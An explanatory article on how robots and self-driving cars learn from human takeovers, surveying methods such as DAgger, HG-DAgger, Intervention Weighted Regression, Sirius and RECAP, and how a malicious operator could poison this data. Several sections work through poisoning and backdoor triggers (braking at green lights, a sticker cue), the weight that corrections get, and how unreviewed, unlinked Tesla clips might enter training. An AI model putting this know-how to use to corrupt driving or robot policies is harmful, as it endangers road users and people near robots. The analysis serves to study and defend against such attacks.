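# Malicious driver takeovers and operator corrections as poisoned training data for robots and self-driving cars

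## How does a robot or car learn from a human takeover?

Many robots and self-driving cars keep learning after they enter service, partly from takeovers, in which a human seizes control from the running system. Roboticists also call a takeover an intervention, and people who work on cars call it a disengagement. The operator is the human who takes over, whether a customer at the wheel, a paid safety driver or someone guiding a robot arm. The operator's actions while in control are the correction. Training software often treats corrections as examples of correct behavior, which is reasonable because people mostly take over when the machine is getting something wrong. But this also lets anyone who can reach the controls add training data, including someone who wants the machine to behave badly.

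*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) uses driver takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When a driver takes over, for example by braking hard because the software is slowing too gently for a pedestrian, the car saves a 60-second recording, half from before the takeover and half from after. It includes camera and laser-scanner data, the paths the software planned, and what the driver then did. A filter later removes recordings with missing sensor data or breaks in the car's path, but neither fault is related to whether the driver was right to brake. After filtering, 11,162 takeovers remained, or about four million frames.

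The simplest method is to train the software to plan, for each recorded frame, the path that the car actually followed over the next six seconds. In a frame from two seconds before the driver braked, that path begins with the software's own weak braking and ends with the driver's hard braking. Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of the network that generate paths and select among them. A manufacturer can then send the new version to customers' cars wirelessly.

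Retraining the software to imitate drivers' takeovers helps somewhat. On 587 difficult traffic scenes, rebuilt in simulation from takeovers not used in training, the deployed software succeeded in 70.87% and the retrained version in 75.30%. The retrained version did much better at left turns across oncoming traffic but slightly worse when another car cut in. According to Ren and colleagues, some drivers react late and others take over when the software's plan was fine, and plain imitation can pick up both habits. Their own method copies the driver's correction to moments up to 2.5 seconds earlier. For the six seconds before a takeover, a scoring network then selects the training target from these earlier versions, the software's own plans and the original recording. This raised the success rate to 81.60%. In one simulated scene, the deployed software slowed at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian,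 while the version trained on the refined targets braked sooner, at about 3.8 m/s², and came almost to a stop. From the moment of the takeover onward, the method still uses the driver's recorded path as the target.

### Copying what the human did

The learned program that maps what a car or robot senses to what it does is its policy. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions that humans took in recorded situations. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of situation and human action. Write s for a situation, a for what the human did in it, and π(s) for what the policy would do. Behavior cloning looks for the policy with the smallest loss

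L(π) = E[‖π(s) − a‖²],

which is the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's, averaged over all recorded pairs. *DTCCL* (2025), a study of self-driving buses, uses this version. Some policies output probabilities instead of a single action. For them the loss is −E[log π(a | s)], as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, set out in their survey of robot learning; it is small when the policy gives the human's action a high probability. Nothing in either formula measures whether a was a good thing to do.

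A policy can do very well on this loss and still fail on the road or in the air. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) describes this problem in a small drone trained to fly through a forest. The human pilots turned away from trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned policy was less precise and eventually headed straight for a tree, from closer than any pilot had come. The data had no examples of the hard turn it needed.

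Compounding error occurs when a small mistake leads to a situation that the training data do not cover, where another mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated the worst case in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations that the human would visit, and the task lasts T steps, it has T chances to make its first mistake. After that it may go wrong at every remaining step, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about T²ε. A car that replans ten times a second takes a hundred steps in ten seconds. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes over those steps is about ten in the worst case, compared with 0.1 without compounding.

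The worst case is even more severe for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that if the imitating policy is smooth and deterministic, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and the human's behavior is simple. More complex policies reduce this effect. In their simulations, using a diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually removing noise, helped, and having the policy commit to several actions at a time helped further. Training data that spread widely around the human's usual path also help. If the physical system may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth, which is one argument for going back to the human for more answers.

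### DAgger: asking the expert again

The classic way of going back is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. The literature calls whoever supplies the answers "the expert". The procedure runs as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and behavior cloning on these recordings produces a first policy.
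2. The policy runs by itself and gets into whatever situations its own mistakes lead to.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers then keep the policy that performs best on validation data. In an optional variant, the machine executes either the expert's action or the policy's at each time step, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing the policy's action increases from round to round.

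Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. More laps of human driving did not improve behavior cloning, because the laps were all much alike and a human who stays in the middle of the track never demonstrates how to get back from the edge. Each round of DAgger used one lap, or about 1,000 labeled frames. After five rounds the policy almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did.

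J is the total cost that a driver, human or learned, accumulates over a task of T steps. Behavior cloning guarantees J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε, while DAgger, after enough rounds, guarantees roughly J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε. In the DAgger bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert drives from then on. As long as the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, u stays small and J grows in proportion to T.

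Both guarantees have J(expert) on the right-hand side, so they limit only how much worse the policy can be than the expert, however good or bad the expert is. If the expert drives badly on purpose, J(expert) is large and the bound is useless, but training still fits the expert's labels as closely as it can.

### Why the human decides when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts because in step 3 they label situations while the policy is in control, so their commands have no effect. In the drone experiments, Ross and colleagues found that pilots using a joystick this way turned too hard because they never felt the drone respond. The pilots also reacted late. The team added a line on the screen showing roughly where each command would have sent the drone, and let pilots label the video at a third of its speed. It also let pilots take over to prevent crashes.

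*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot study in which ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by steering it themselves and once by labeling its attempts afterward. With 60 training runs, the policies trained on steering succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained on the labels, which were often inconsistent.

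The coin-toss variant gives the human control only in fragments. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this feels to drivers like lag in the steering, and that they change their behavior to compensate. Its alternative, human-gated DAgger, lets the human decide when to switch. The policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human then takes sole control until the car is safe again, and hands control back. Only the human's actions from these stretches become new labels. The rest works as in DAgger, with the new labels added to the data and the policy retrained before it drives again.

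HG-DAgger also learns a safety threshold from the takeovers. Its policy is an ensemble of several neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures "doubt", which should be high in situations that the training data hardly cover. Whenever the human takes over, the system logs the doubt at that instant. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of the log, because the policies in use during the latest takeovers were most like the final one. Any situation with doubt at or below the threshold counts as safe.

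In simulation, finished policies that started in situations counted as safe under the threshold had about 12 times fewer collisions per meter and 20 times fewer road departures than those that started elsewhere. A fairly small increase in the threshold caused dangerous parts of the road to be counted as safe. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess finished policies. They left for later work the possibility of using it to trigger a switch to a more cautious controller. If a car did use it that way, the timing of takeovers would matter as much as the steering, because an operator who kept waiting until the policy had gone badly wrong would presumably raise the threshold.

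Kelly and colleagues also tried the method on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars. In the test drives, behavior cloning produced one collision and six road departures, DAgger one of each, and HG-DAgger none. They note that there was too little driving for statistical significance. A stronger argument for human gating on physical machines is that it is practical. A takeover prevents a crash that would otherwise become training data, and it uses a skill people already have. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, compare it to the way a driver supervises cruise control, watching until the car starts to skid, then grabbing the wheel, straightening the car out and letting go. Labeling every situation that a policy visits is impractical in many applications, and much of the labeling is redundant.

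*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, lists human takeover as an established way to gather training data on real robots. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies a human-gated loop to a clothes-folding robot whose policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), another VLA, keeps only corrections from episodes that ended in success and weights every retained sample equally. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, corrections made on several machines update one shared policy, so what an operator does on one robot changes how the others behave. Collecting corrections this way requires someone to stand by while a real robot fails. *HIL-UMI* (2026) collects data without the robot and reports doing so 5.63 times faster.

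*UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that existing systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the machine, decide when to step in and produce the corrective action. With human gating, the same person thus chooses both which situations enter the training data and which corrective actions are recorded for them.

### When the correction is wrong

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained policy behaves as an attacker wants. An operator poisons the data by repeatedly taking over at green lights to brake, hoping the next version of the software will do the same. A backdoor is harmful behavior that poisoning ties to a cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the policy behaves normally. If the operator brakes only when the car ahead carries a certain sticker, the sticker could become a trigger, and test drives without it would not reveal the backdoor.

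Most bad takeovers are not poisoning, and many come from well-meaning operators who brake late, turn too hard or misjudge a gap. When such errors scatter in all directions, more data can compensate for them. In one simulation, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, and the policies still reached the teacher's level, though they needed more examples. Human reaction time is harder to correct for because it always makes responses late, so averaging more of them still gives a late response.

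In other takeovers, the operator drives well but steps in because of personal taste or circumstance, not because the policy failed. Someone may dislike the lane the car has chosen or want to stop at a shop. *DRARL* (2025), which works with disengagements of real robotaxis, checks whether the policy's behavior explains the takeover. If it doesn't, the method classes the case as "casual" and leaves the policy unchanged.

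A malicious takeover differs from both in its purpose. The operator chooses the moment and the action for their effect after retraining. Such an operator need not be clumsy or erratic. A capable one could repeat the same smooth maneuver every time, so more data from that person would train the system more strongly to copy it.

Some projects check the expert's takeovers and discard the bad ones. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in simulation, using a scripted program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic as the expert. Even so, it discarded takeovers in which the expert crashed, left the route or got stuck. These checks would miss some malicious corrections, such as braking for no reason on an empty road.

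Gao and colleagues say that adding corrections to the data helps only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. HG-DAgger and its successors rely on the operator for both in rare and difficult situations, where the data may contain few other recordings to contradict a bad correction. Because training treats the operator as the expert, an adversary in that role could teach the system bad behavior.

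## How much does training trust a takeover?

In plain behavior cloning every recorded pair has the same weight, so takeovers that make up 2% of the data also make up 2% of the average that training minimizes. Most methods designed for takeovers raise that share. Some also relabel the robot's own actions according to when the human stepped in. With a weight w on each sample, the behavior-cloning loss becomes

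L(π) = E[w · ‖π(s) − a‖²].

In the methods below, w depends on whether a human was in control at that moment and, in some, on how soon afterward a human took control. None of them makes w depend on who took over.

### Half of every training batch

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, built a system through which people supervise a simulated robot arm from a web browser. A user watches the arm on video, holds down a button on a smartphone to take over, and moves the phone to move the arm. Their training method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the corrections in one dataset and everything else in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. The policy minimizes

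‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where I marks a sample from a takeover and R a sample from the rest.

Splitting the training weight equally between takeover samples and ordinary ones can give each takeover sample far more weight than an ordinary one. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 samples, 2,000 of them from takeovers. Each takeover sample then gets 50%/2,000, or 0.025%, of the weight, and each of the other 98,000 gets about 0.0005%, so one takeover sample counts as much as 49 ordinary ones. If 100 of the takeover samples are malicious, the equal split raises their share of the weight from 0.1% to 2.5%. At 20 commands a second, a rate that Mandlekar and colleagues use as an illustration, 100 samples take five seconds to record.

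The size of the whole dataset drops out of this calculation. With m malicious samples among n takeover samples, the malicious share is m/(2n), so another million ordinary samples would not dilute it. More honest takeovers would, but operators have less reason to take over as the policy improves. HG-DAgger, which discards the robot's own actions, can give takeovers an even larger share. If all 98,000 ordinary samples were the robot's own, the malicious ones would make up 5% of what remained, before counting any initial demonstrations. (A share of the weight is also not a measure of the effect on the policy, which depends on how many honest samples cover the same situations.)

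The designers gave corrections extra weight because they are scarce and cover the places where the policy fails. Many manipulation tasks have bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions works. People tend to take over as the robot approaches a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so their corrections show where the bottleneck is and how to get past it. The other half of the batch keeps the new policy close to the old one. Without it, retraining could change the robot's behavior so much that the robot would start failing in new places, for which no corrections exist.

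Mandlekar and colleagues also give a formal justification, and here the assumption about the human is explicit. They treat each round of takeovers as the human's choice of a data distribution q that maximizes

E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p_π).

R is the return, a measure of how well the task went, and the KL term penalizes data that are far from what the current policy would produce. Training then fits the policy to q, and the two steps alternate. The policy should improve from round to round because the human chooses q to make R large. If an operator wanted R to be small, there would be no reason to expect this improvement, but the training step would run exactly as before.

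With cooperative operators, the equal split improved success rates considerably. In a task where the arm threads a rod through a ring, the starting policy succeeded 58.0% of the time. After three rounds of takeovers by one operator, the equal split raised this to 87.3%, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for uniform sampling from all the data. In a coffee-machine task with three operators, the equal split averaged 87.5%, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger. Because each method had collected takeovers with its own intermediate policies, the team also trained the methods on one another's rod-threading data. The equal split beat uniform sampling by ten percentage points on the data collected with uniform sampling, but by only about one point on the data collected with the equal split. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from which takeovers end up in the dataset, and the rest from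 the weighting.

These experiments all ran in simulation. Mandlekar and colleagues call the method ideal for crowdsourcing because it also worked on takeovers gathered with other methods' policies. If takeovers were crowdsourced, training would apply the same factor of 49 to those from any stranger with a phone.

### The robot's last two seconds

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, kept the 50% share for takeovers and added a judgment about timing. Their system, Sirius, sorts samples into four classes: initial demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 robot actions before each takeover, and all other robot actions. If P(c) is the share of class c in the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training, each sample in the class gets the weight

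w = P*(c) / P(c).

Takeovers get half of the training weight, and the 15 actions before each takeover get none. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot actions get the rest.

Suppose the dataset of 100,000 samples includes 10,000 demonstration samples and 2,000 takeover samples from 100 separate takeovers. Another 1,500 samples are then robot actions from just before those takeovers, and the remaining 86,500 are ordinary robot actions. Each takeover sample has a weight of 25, each demonstration sample 1 and each ordinary robot action about 0.46, so one takeover sample counts as much as about 54 ordinary robot actions.

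The number 15 comes from the operator's reaction time, which averaged about two seconds. Liu and colleagues reason that a robot usually behaves sensibly when left alone, so its actions just before a takeover were probably mistakes. A takeover therefore adds the human's actions to the training data and deletes about two seconds of the robot's, even if the robot was doing nothing wrong.

The abstract describes this as weighting samples by "approximated human trust", meaning the human's trust in the robot. An operator who leaves the robot alone presumably trusts it, and one who takes over has stopped trusting it. Sirius has no trust weight for operators, which would be a number that scales how much one operator's corrections count based on trust in that operator.

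Sirius outperformed the best competing methods by 8% in two simulated assembly tasks and by 27% in two tasks on a real arm. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 trials. When the team varied the share of training that came from takeovers, performance peaked at one half. The team suggests that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the rest of the data.

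Liu and colleagues also capped the system's memory at 500 episodes and compared rules for choosing which ones to delete. Deleting the episodes with the fewest takeovers first worked best. It matched or beat keeping every episode, and training converged twice as fast. Under this rule, an operator who takes over often also influences which episodes are kept. Each task had a single operator, so the experiments could not show what happens when operators disagree. They acknowledge that the results may reflect the operator's skill and tolerance for risk.

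### When nobody takes over

A supervisor who watches the robot and does nothing also provides information. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turn this into a training signal. They assume that the human considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it departs. The policy has a learned cost Q(s, a) and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training tries to satisfy three conditions, with B as a fixed threshold:

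- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions while the human lets it drive.
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the human's action a during a takeover and every alternative a′.

Each violation adds to the loss in proportion to its size. If B is 0 and the robot's action at an undisturbed moment has a cost of 0.3, the loss grows by 0.3. If the cost is −0.2, the condition already holds and nothing is added. The first condition requires only that the robot's action be acceptable, whereas the third requires the human's action to be the best available. The test car chose among 64 short maneuvers, so each moment of human control required one maneuver to rank above the other 63.

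The car was one-tenth scale, and the second condition covered its last 15 steps before each takeover. Expert Intervention Learning needed 311 samples of human control to learn a right turn without collisions. HG-DAgger needed 223, but its finished policy weaved. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while Expert Intervention Learning could also learn from the long, smooth stretches when nobody touched the controls.

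Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two conditions alone are enough to find a policy close to the best available, as judged by those two conditions. A car could therefore learn just from the times when someone pressed an emergency stop. The guarantee is relative to the human's line between good and bad, much as DAgger's is relative to the expert.

In two simulations, Spencer and colleagues used experts who drew a poor line between good and bad situations. In one, the expert almost never took over, and the car, with neither corrections nor demonstrations, failed to learn. In the other, a racing game, the expert was a neural network that gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so some bad situations were labeled good and some good ones bad. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. They take this as an indication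 of what a novice supervisor might do. The network was inconsistent by accident, and they did not test an expert who consistently drew the line in the wrong place.

Expert Intervention Learning has a fixed rule for what a takeover means. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, replace the rule with a statistical model of when people step in. In their model an operator compares the action he or she would take with the action the robot seems about to take, and the probability of a takeover is

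Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The model also assumes that operators are slightly noisy experts, who choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's true value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities. Training can therefore replace the unknown values with log probabilities from the policy being trained, which stands in for the operator. It searches for the policy that best explains why the human took over at some moments and not at others.

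Suppose a car can either brake or accelerate, its operator is sure that it will accelerate, and c = 1. If the policy in training gives braking a probability of 90%, the model predicts a takeover with a probability of about 81%. If the policy gives each action 50%, the predicted probability is 16%. A takeover is therefore evidence for braking, even apart from what the operator did next, and the absence of one is evidence for accelerating. A second loss term, with equal weight, trains the policy to imitate the operator's actions during takeovers.

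On a real arm pushing a block through a matching hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while competing imitation methods improved little. It also scored best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but the simulated humans there took over according to the same model that the method assumes. In a fairer test with ten volunteers, that model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did. One limitation Korkmaz and Bıyık list is that operators must have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. The assumption that operators know which actions are good matters at least as much here, because it determines how training uses every moment, with or without a takeover.

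### Takeovers as penalties and preferences

RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible. As Korkmaz and Bıyık describe it, the reward is negative wherever a human takes over and zero everywhere else, so a policy scores highest if it never provokes a takeover. The reward does not depend on what the human does after taking control, so a clumsy correction earns the same penalty as a skillful one made at the same moment. RLIF therefore relies heavily on when the operator takes over and much less on how the operator then drives. It did poorly in most of Korkmaz and Bıyık's comparisons, possibly because it had too few samples.

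TakeAD, the driving method that Liu and colleagues tested with a scripted expert in simulation, learns from takeovers in two stages. The first is imitation in the style of DAgger, with the takeovers added to the original demonstrations. The second is preference optimization, a technique from language-model training that learns from pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. For each moment of a takeover, the expert's action a_E is the better one and the policy's own most probable action a_P is the worse one. The loss is

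−log σ(β log π(a_E | s) − β log π(a_P | s) − γ) + log σ(−γ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are both 0.1. The loss is zero if the expert's action is already the policy's first choice. Otherwise training makes a_E more probable and a_P less so. Plain imitation, Liu and colleagues argue, raises the probability of good actions without doing enough to suppress bad ones.

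Training treats the policy's action as the worse one simply because the expert was in control. The expert takes over for two seconds when it foresees a collision, or merely when its steering command differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. The expert is fallible, and succeeds on 83.49% of the benchmark's routes when it drives by itself.

One round of both stages raised the policy's success rate on those routes from 25.35% to 34.88%. Imitation alone reached 29.82% and preference optimization alone 33.18%. After four rounds the rate was 40.83%, and further rounds did not raise it. Imitation makes one pass over the demonstrations and all takeovers so far, whereas preference optimization makes ten passes over only the latest takeovers, so in that stage a bad takeover would not be diluted by ordinary driving.

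### RECAP and the forced positive label

The methods so far infer quality from the fact that a human took over. RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has an independent way to judge actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.6}^*$*, used it to train a VLA that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes.
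2. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how far the robot is from finishing.
3. The policy trains on the same recordings, with a label on each action that indicates whether it made good progress.

The value function learns from a simple reward. Each time step costs one point, and an attempt that fails costs a large extra penalty. The value V(o) of what the robot currently observes is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go, or a very low number if failure is likely. The advantage of an action compares the progress that followed it with the time that passed:

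A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o after N steps) − V(o now).

During training on a specific task N is 50, or about one second of robot motion. Suppose the robot is 600 steps from a folded shirt and, 50 steps later, is 520 steps away. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it were still 580 steps away, the advantage would be −30. (The real system rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

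An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the label "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". For most tasks Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the latest round of attempts counted as positive. The label goes into the policy as text, after the instruction and before the action. The loss, with ℓ for the instruction and I for the label, is

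−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ).

In practice the team left the label out 30% of the time instead of tuning α. They don't have to discard any data, because clumsy actions teach the policy what usually follows the negative label. Once the robot is deployed, its input always includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that carried that label in training.

Human corrections bypass the threshold because Amin and colleagues label every action in a correction as positive, regardless of the value function's output. They found this useful and consider it reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". Later they concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to refine details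 such as speed.

In the shirt example, a robot action with an advantage of −30 would normally be labeled negative, but a human correction that set the task back by the same amount would be labeled positive. The deployed robot tries to reproduce behavior labeled positive. The value function also trains on the episode, and its estimate might reflect the setback, but that estimate doesn't affect the correction's label.

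On making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP's use of data from the robot's attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. How much the corrections contributed is less clear. Two of the experiments used no corrections. In one, the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds. In the other, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly used 360 corrected attempts and 600 autonomous ones in each round, and its throughput doubled after two rounds. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of forcing the labels to be positive.

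Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adopted the same rule in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, which adapts RECAP to a humanoid robot that moves bags of chips from a trolley to a supermarket shelf. They compute advantages in almost the same way and, citing RECAP, label all human corrections positive regardless of the estimated advantage, so that training consistently reinforces recoveries. The robot succeeded in 16 of 50 trials before this stage, 21 after one round and 11 after two. With so few trials, the first change could be chance. The team attributes the later drop to the robot's own attempts crowding out the human demonstrations. The experiment does not test whether labeling every correction positive helped or hurt.

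### Letting a learned value judge the correction

RECAP could drop the exception and let the value function label corrections like any other action. Another option is to use the advantage as a weight. Advantage-weighted regression, an established technique in reinforcement learning, imitates each action with a weight that grows with its advantage, typically

w = exp(A/β).

If β is 30 steps, a correction that gained 30 steps would get a weight of about 2.7, and one that lost 30 steps would get about 0.37. The helpful correction would count about seven times as much as the harmful one. Under Intervention Weighted Regression, each would count 49 times as much as an ordinary sample.

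There is little evidence that this works for corrections. Amin and colleagues found that advantage-weighted regression produced slower policies than RECAP, but they ran the comparison on the T-shirt task, where the data from the robot's attempts contained no corrections. Liu and colleagues came closer to a test when they trained a method with learned values on data from Sirius, and it did clearly worse than their fixed weights. Even that method favored the human from the start, because the team gave a reward of 0.25 for each moment of human control and −0.25 for each moment just before the human took over.

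They suggest that the result was poor because the operator always rescued the task, so every recorded episode ended in success. A value function learns to recognize bad actions partly from the failures that follow them, and these data contained no failures. The same problem would apply to many deployed robots, and to cars on real roads, where drivers also take over to prevent failures.

A learned value function can also give a negative label to behavior that people want. The chip-stocking robot was supposed to return to its starting position after placing each bag. The value function was highest when the bag was on the shelf, so turning back looked like lost progress and got the negative label. Before this training, the robot could place four bags in a row without help. Afterward it stopped after one, and Sala Sisó and colleagues had to command it back to the start. A good correction can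 also look like lost progress, for instance when an operator backs a gripper away from a jammed part to try again. This may be one reason to exempt corrections from the value function, though neither team gives it.

Ren and colleagues' network scores only the seconds before a takeover, not the driver's correction. A network that could also reject the correction would need a standard to score it against, and in RECAP that standard also comes from people, who decide which attempts count as successes. An operator who brakes for no reason but still arrives on time would lower the advantage by only a few steps.

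## Who can take over, and which takeovers reach training?

None of the training methods described so far weights a correction by who made it, so the risk of poisoned data depends heavily on who can take the controls. Car owners, paid drivers, remote staff, robot teleoperators and strangers who upload robot recordings can all supply training examples. Companies check some of these people closely and know almost nothing about others.

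Before a takeover can teach the software anything, the machine has to record it, the owner may have to agree to an upload, and a person or program at the company has to select the recording. Even then, the human's actions may not become labels. Engineers can use the same clip to teach the software what a traffic light looks like, to track down a bug or to build a test scene for simulation. If an operator deliberately brakes at a green light, the clip does harm when the software is trained to copy the braking, but it is still a valid example of what a green light looks like.

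Ren and colleagues describe the whole process from takeover to training for production cars in three Chinese cities, where the path a customer drove after taking over became a training target. The American companies discussed below say much less about what happens to a recording after the upload.

### Customers at the wheel

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, nearly half a million people subscribe to it, at up to $99 a month, and it has driven 10 billion miles. A subscriber needs a Tesla and a driver's license but no background check, and can take over at any speed. FSD counts as Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation. Tesla (2026) notes in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that the driver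 decides when to switch a Level 2 system on or off.

Tesla has collected optional voice notes about takeovers since 2023. It later added a touchscreen question about why the driver had taken over, which disappeared after a few seconds if ignored. Since FSD version 14.3.2, which reached cars in late April 2026, the question stays until the driver chooses Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. Tesla did not announce the change and added it to the release notes afterward. The original choices were Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla replaced Other with Navigation after drivers pointed out that they had no good way to report routing problems.

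Drivers soon found ways around the question. Pressing the microphone button twice records an empty note and clears the screen. Several drivers told Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, that the choices often don't fit and that they tap any of them to get rid of the box. The recorded reason is therefore weak evidence of why someone took over, and a malicious driver could choose Critical every time.

Electrek argues that the compulsory answers give Tesla a cleaner training signal, but this is Electrek's inference, not a statement by Tesla. Lambert also writes that later versions did better at some of the intersections and routes he had complained about. Training on his takeovers could explain this, but so could a corrected map or general software improvements.

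According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car's software processes camera images on board by default, and Tesla receives recordings for "fleet learning" only from owners who opt in. An attacker would opt in, but Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that the company collects these clips only in limited scenarios, so opting in doesn't guarantee that every takeover is uploaded.

In the privacy notice, Tesla also promises not to link fleet-learning recordings to the owner or the car unless they come from a safety event such as a collision or an airbag deployment. Other data about near-accidents, such as when automatic emergency braking intervenes, may include the vehicle identification number. Electrek quoted an earlier assurance from Tesla that nobody could search its system for clips from a specific car, but owners later noticed that Tesla had changed its wording on data sharing.

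If Tesla keeps to this, someone who repeatedly brakes at green lights without hitting anything leaves recordings with no name on them. Tesla could not then give that person a trust weight or, if it discovered one malicious takeover, look up their others. Even the identification number identifies only a car, which several people may drive.

How Tesla uses the clips is less clear. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, which covers passengers in its driverless taxis, says fleet learning teaches the software to recognize things like lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. Malicious braking would barely affect that training, but the notice doesn't rule out other uses. It also mentions one passenger control, an emergency stop. Using it can trigger a safety event, and Tesla associates the resulting clip of up to 30 seconds with an account.

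How much one customer could influence training depends on how many other takeovers the company selects. If a driver makes 50 malicious takeovers in a week when half a million subscribers take over once each, about one in 10,000 takeovers is malicious. In a training set of 11,162 takeovers, the size Ren and colleagues used, those 50 would be about one in 220.

### The people who review the footage

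Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Labelers watch clips from customers' cars, mark examples of good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. Two labelers recalled clips in which FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in a crosswalk and the driver took over at the last second. Labelers in Utah could also see when remote staff took over one of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

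Recordings of takeovers therefore reach people who prepare training material. Reuters does not report whether the labelers judged the driver's actions or whether the software later learned to copy them. Marking the crosswalk clip as bad driving by FSD would be useful even if training ignored everything the human did. Reuters did not see the videos and relied on the former employees' descriptions, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

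Most customers' takeovers presumably never reach a human reviewer, though a reviewer who watched a car stop at a green light on an empty road might well notice that something was wrong. The Utah office had only about 300 workers by the Austin launch in June 2025. If today's subscribers each took over once a week, and every takeover produced a clip, each worker would have to review about 1,700 clips a week, or one every minute and a half in a 40-hour week. Three of the former employees said that the office worked mainly on preparing for Austin, which would have left even less time for everything else.

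Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started labeling projects in response to news stories or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project dealt with railroad crossings, another with sunlight that blinded the cameras. A malicious takeover would probably have a better chance of being selected if it happened in a situation that engineers were already collecting clips of. Labelers see only the clips managers assign them, so a labeler who found a suspicious takeover might have no way to look for others like it.

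### Drivers on the payroll

Companies also pay people to supervise the car from inside. A job advertisement for Tesla's *AI Safety Operator* describes shifts of six to eight hours in engineering vehicles running FSD. The operator looks after passengers, intervenes when necessary and gives feedback on the software. Operators have as much control over the car as customers do, but spend far more hours in it.

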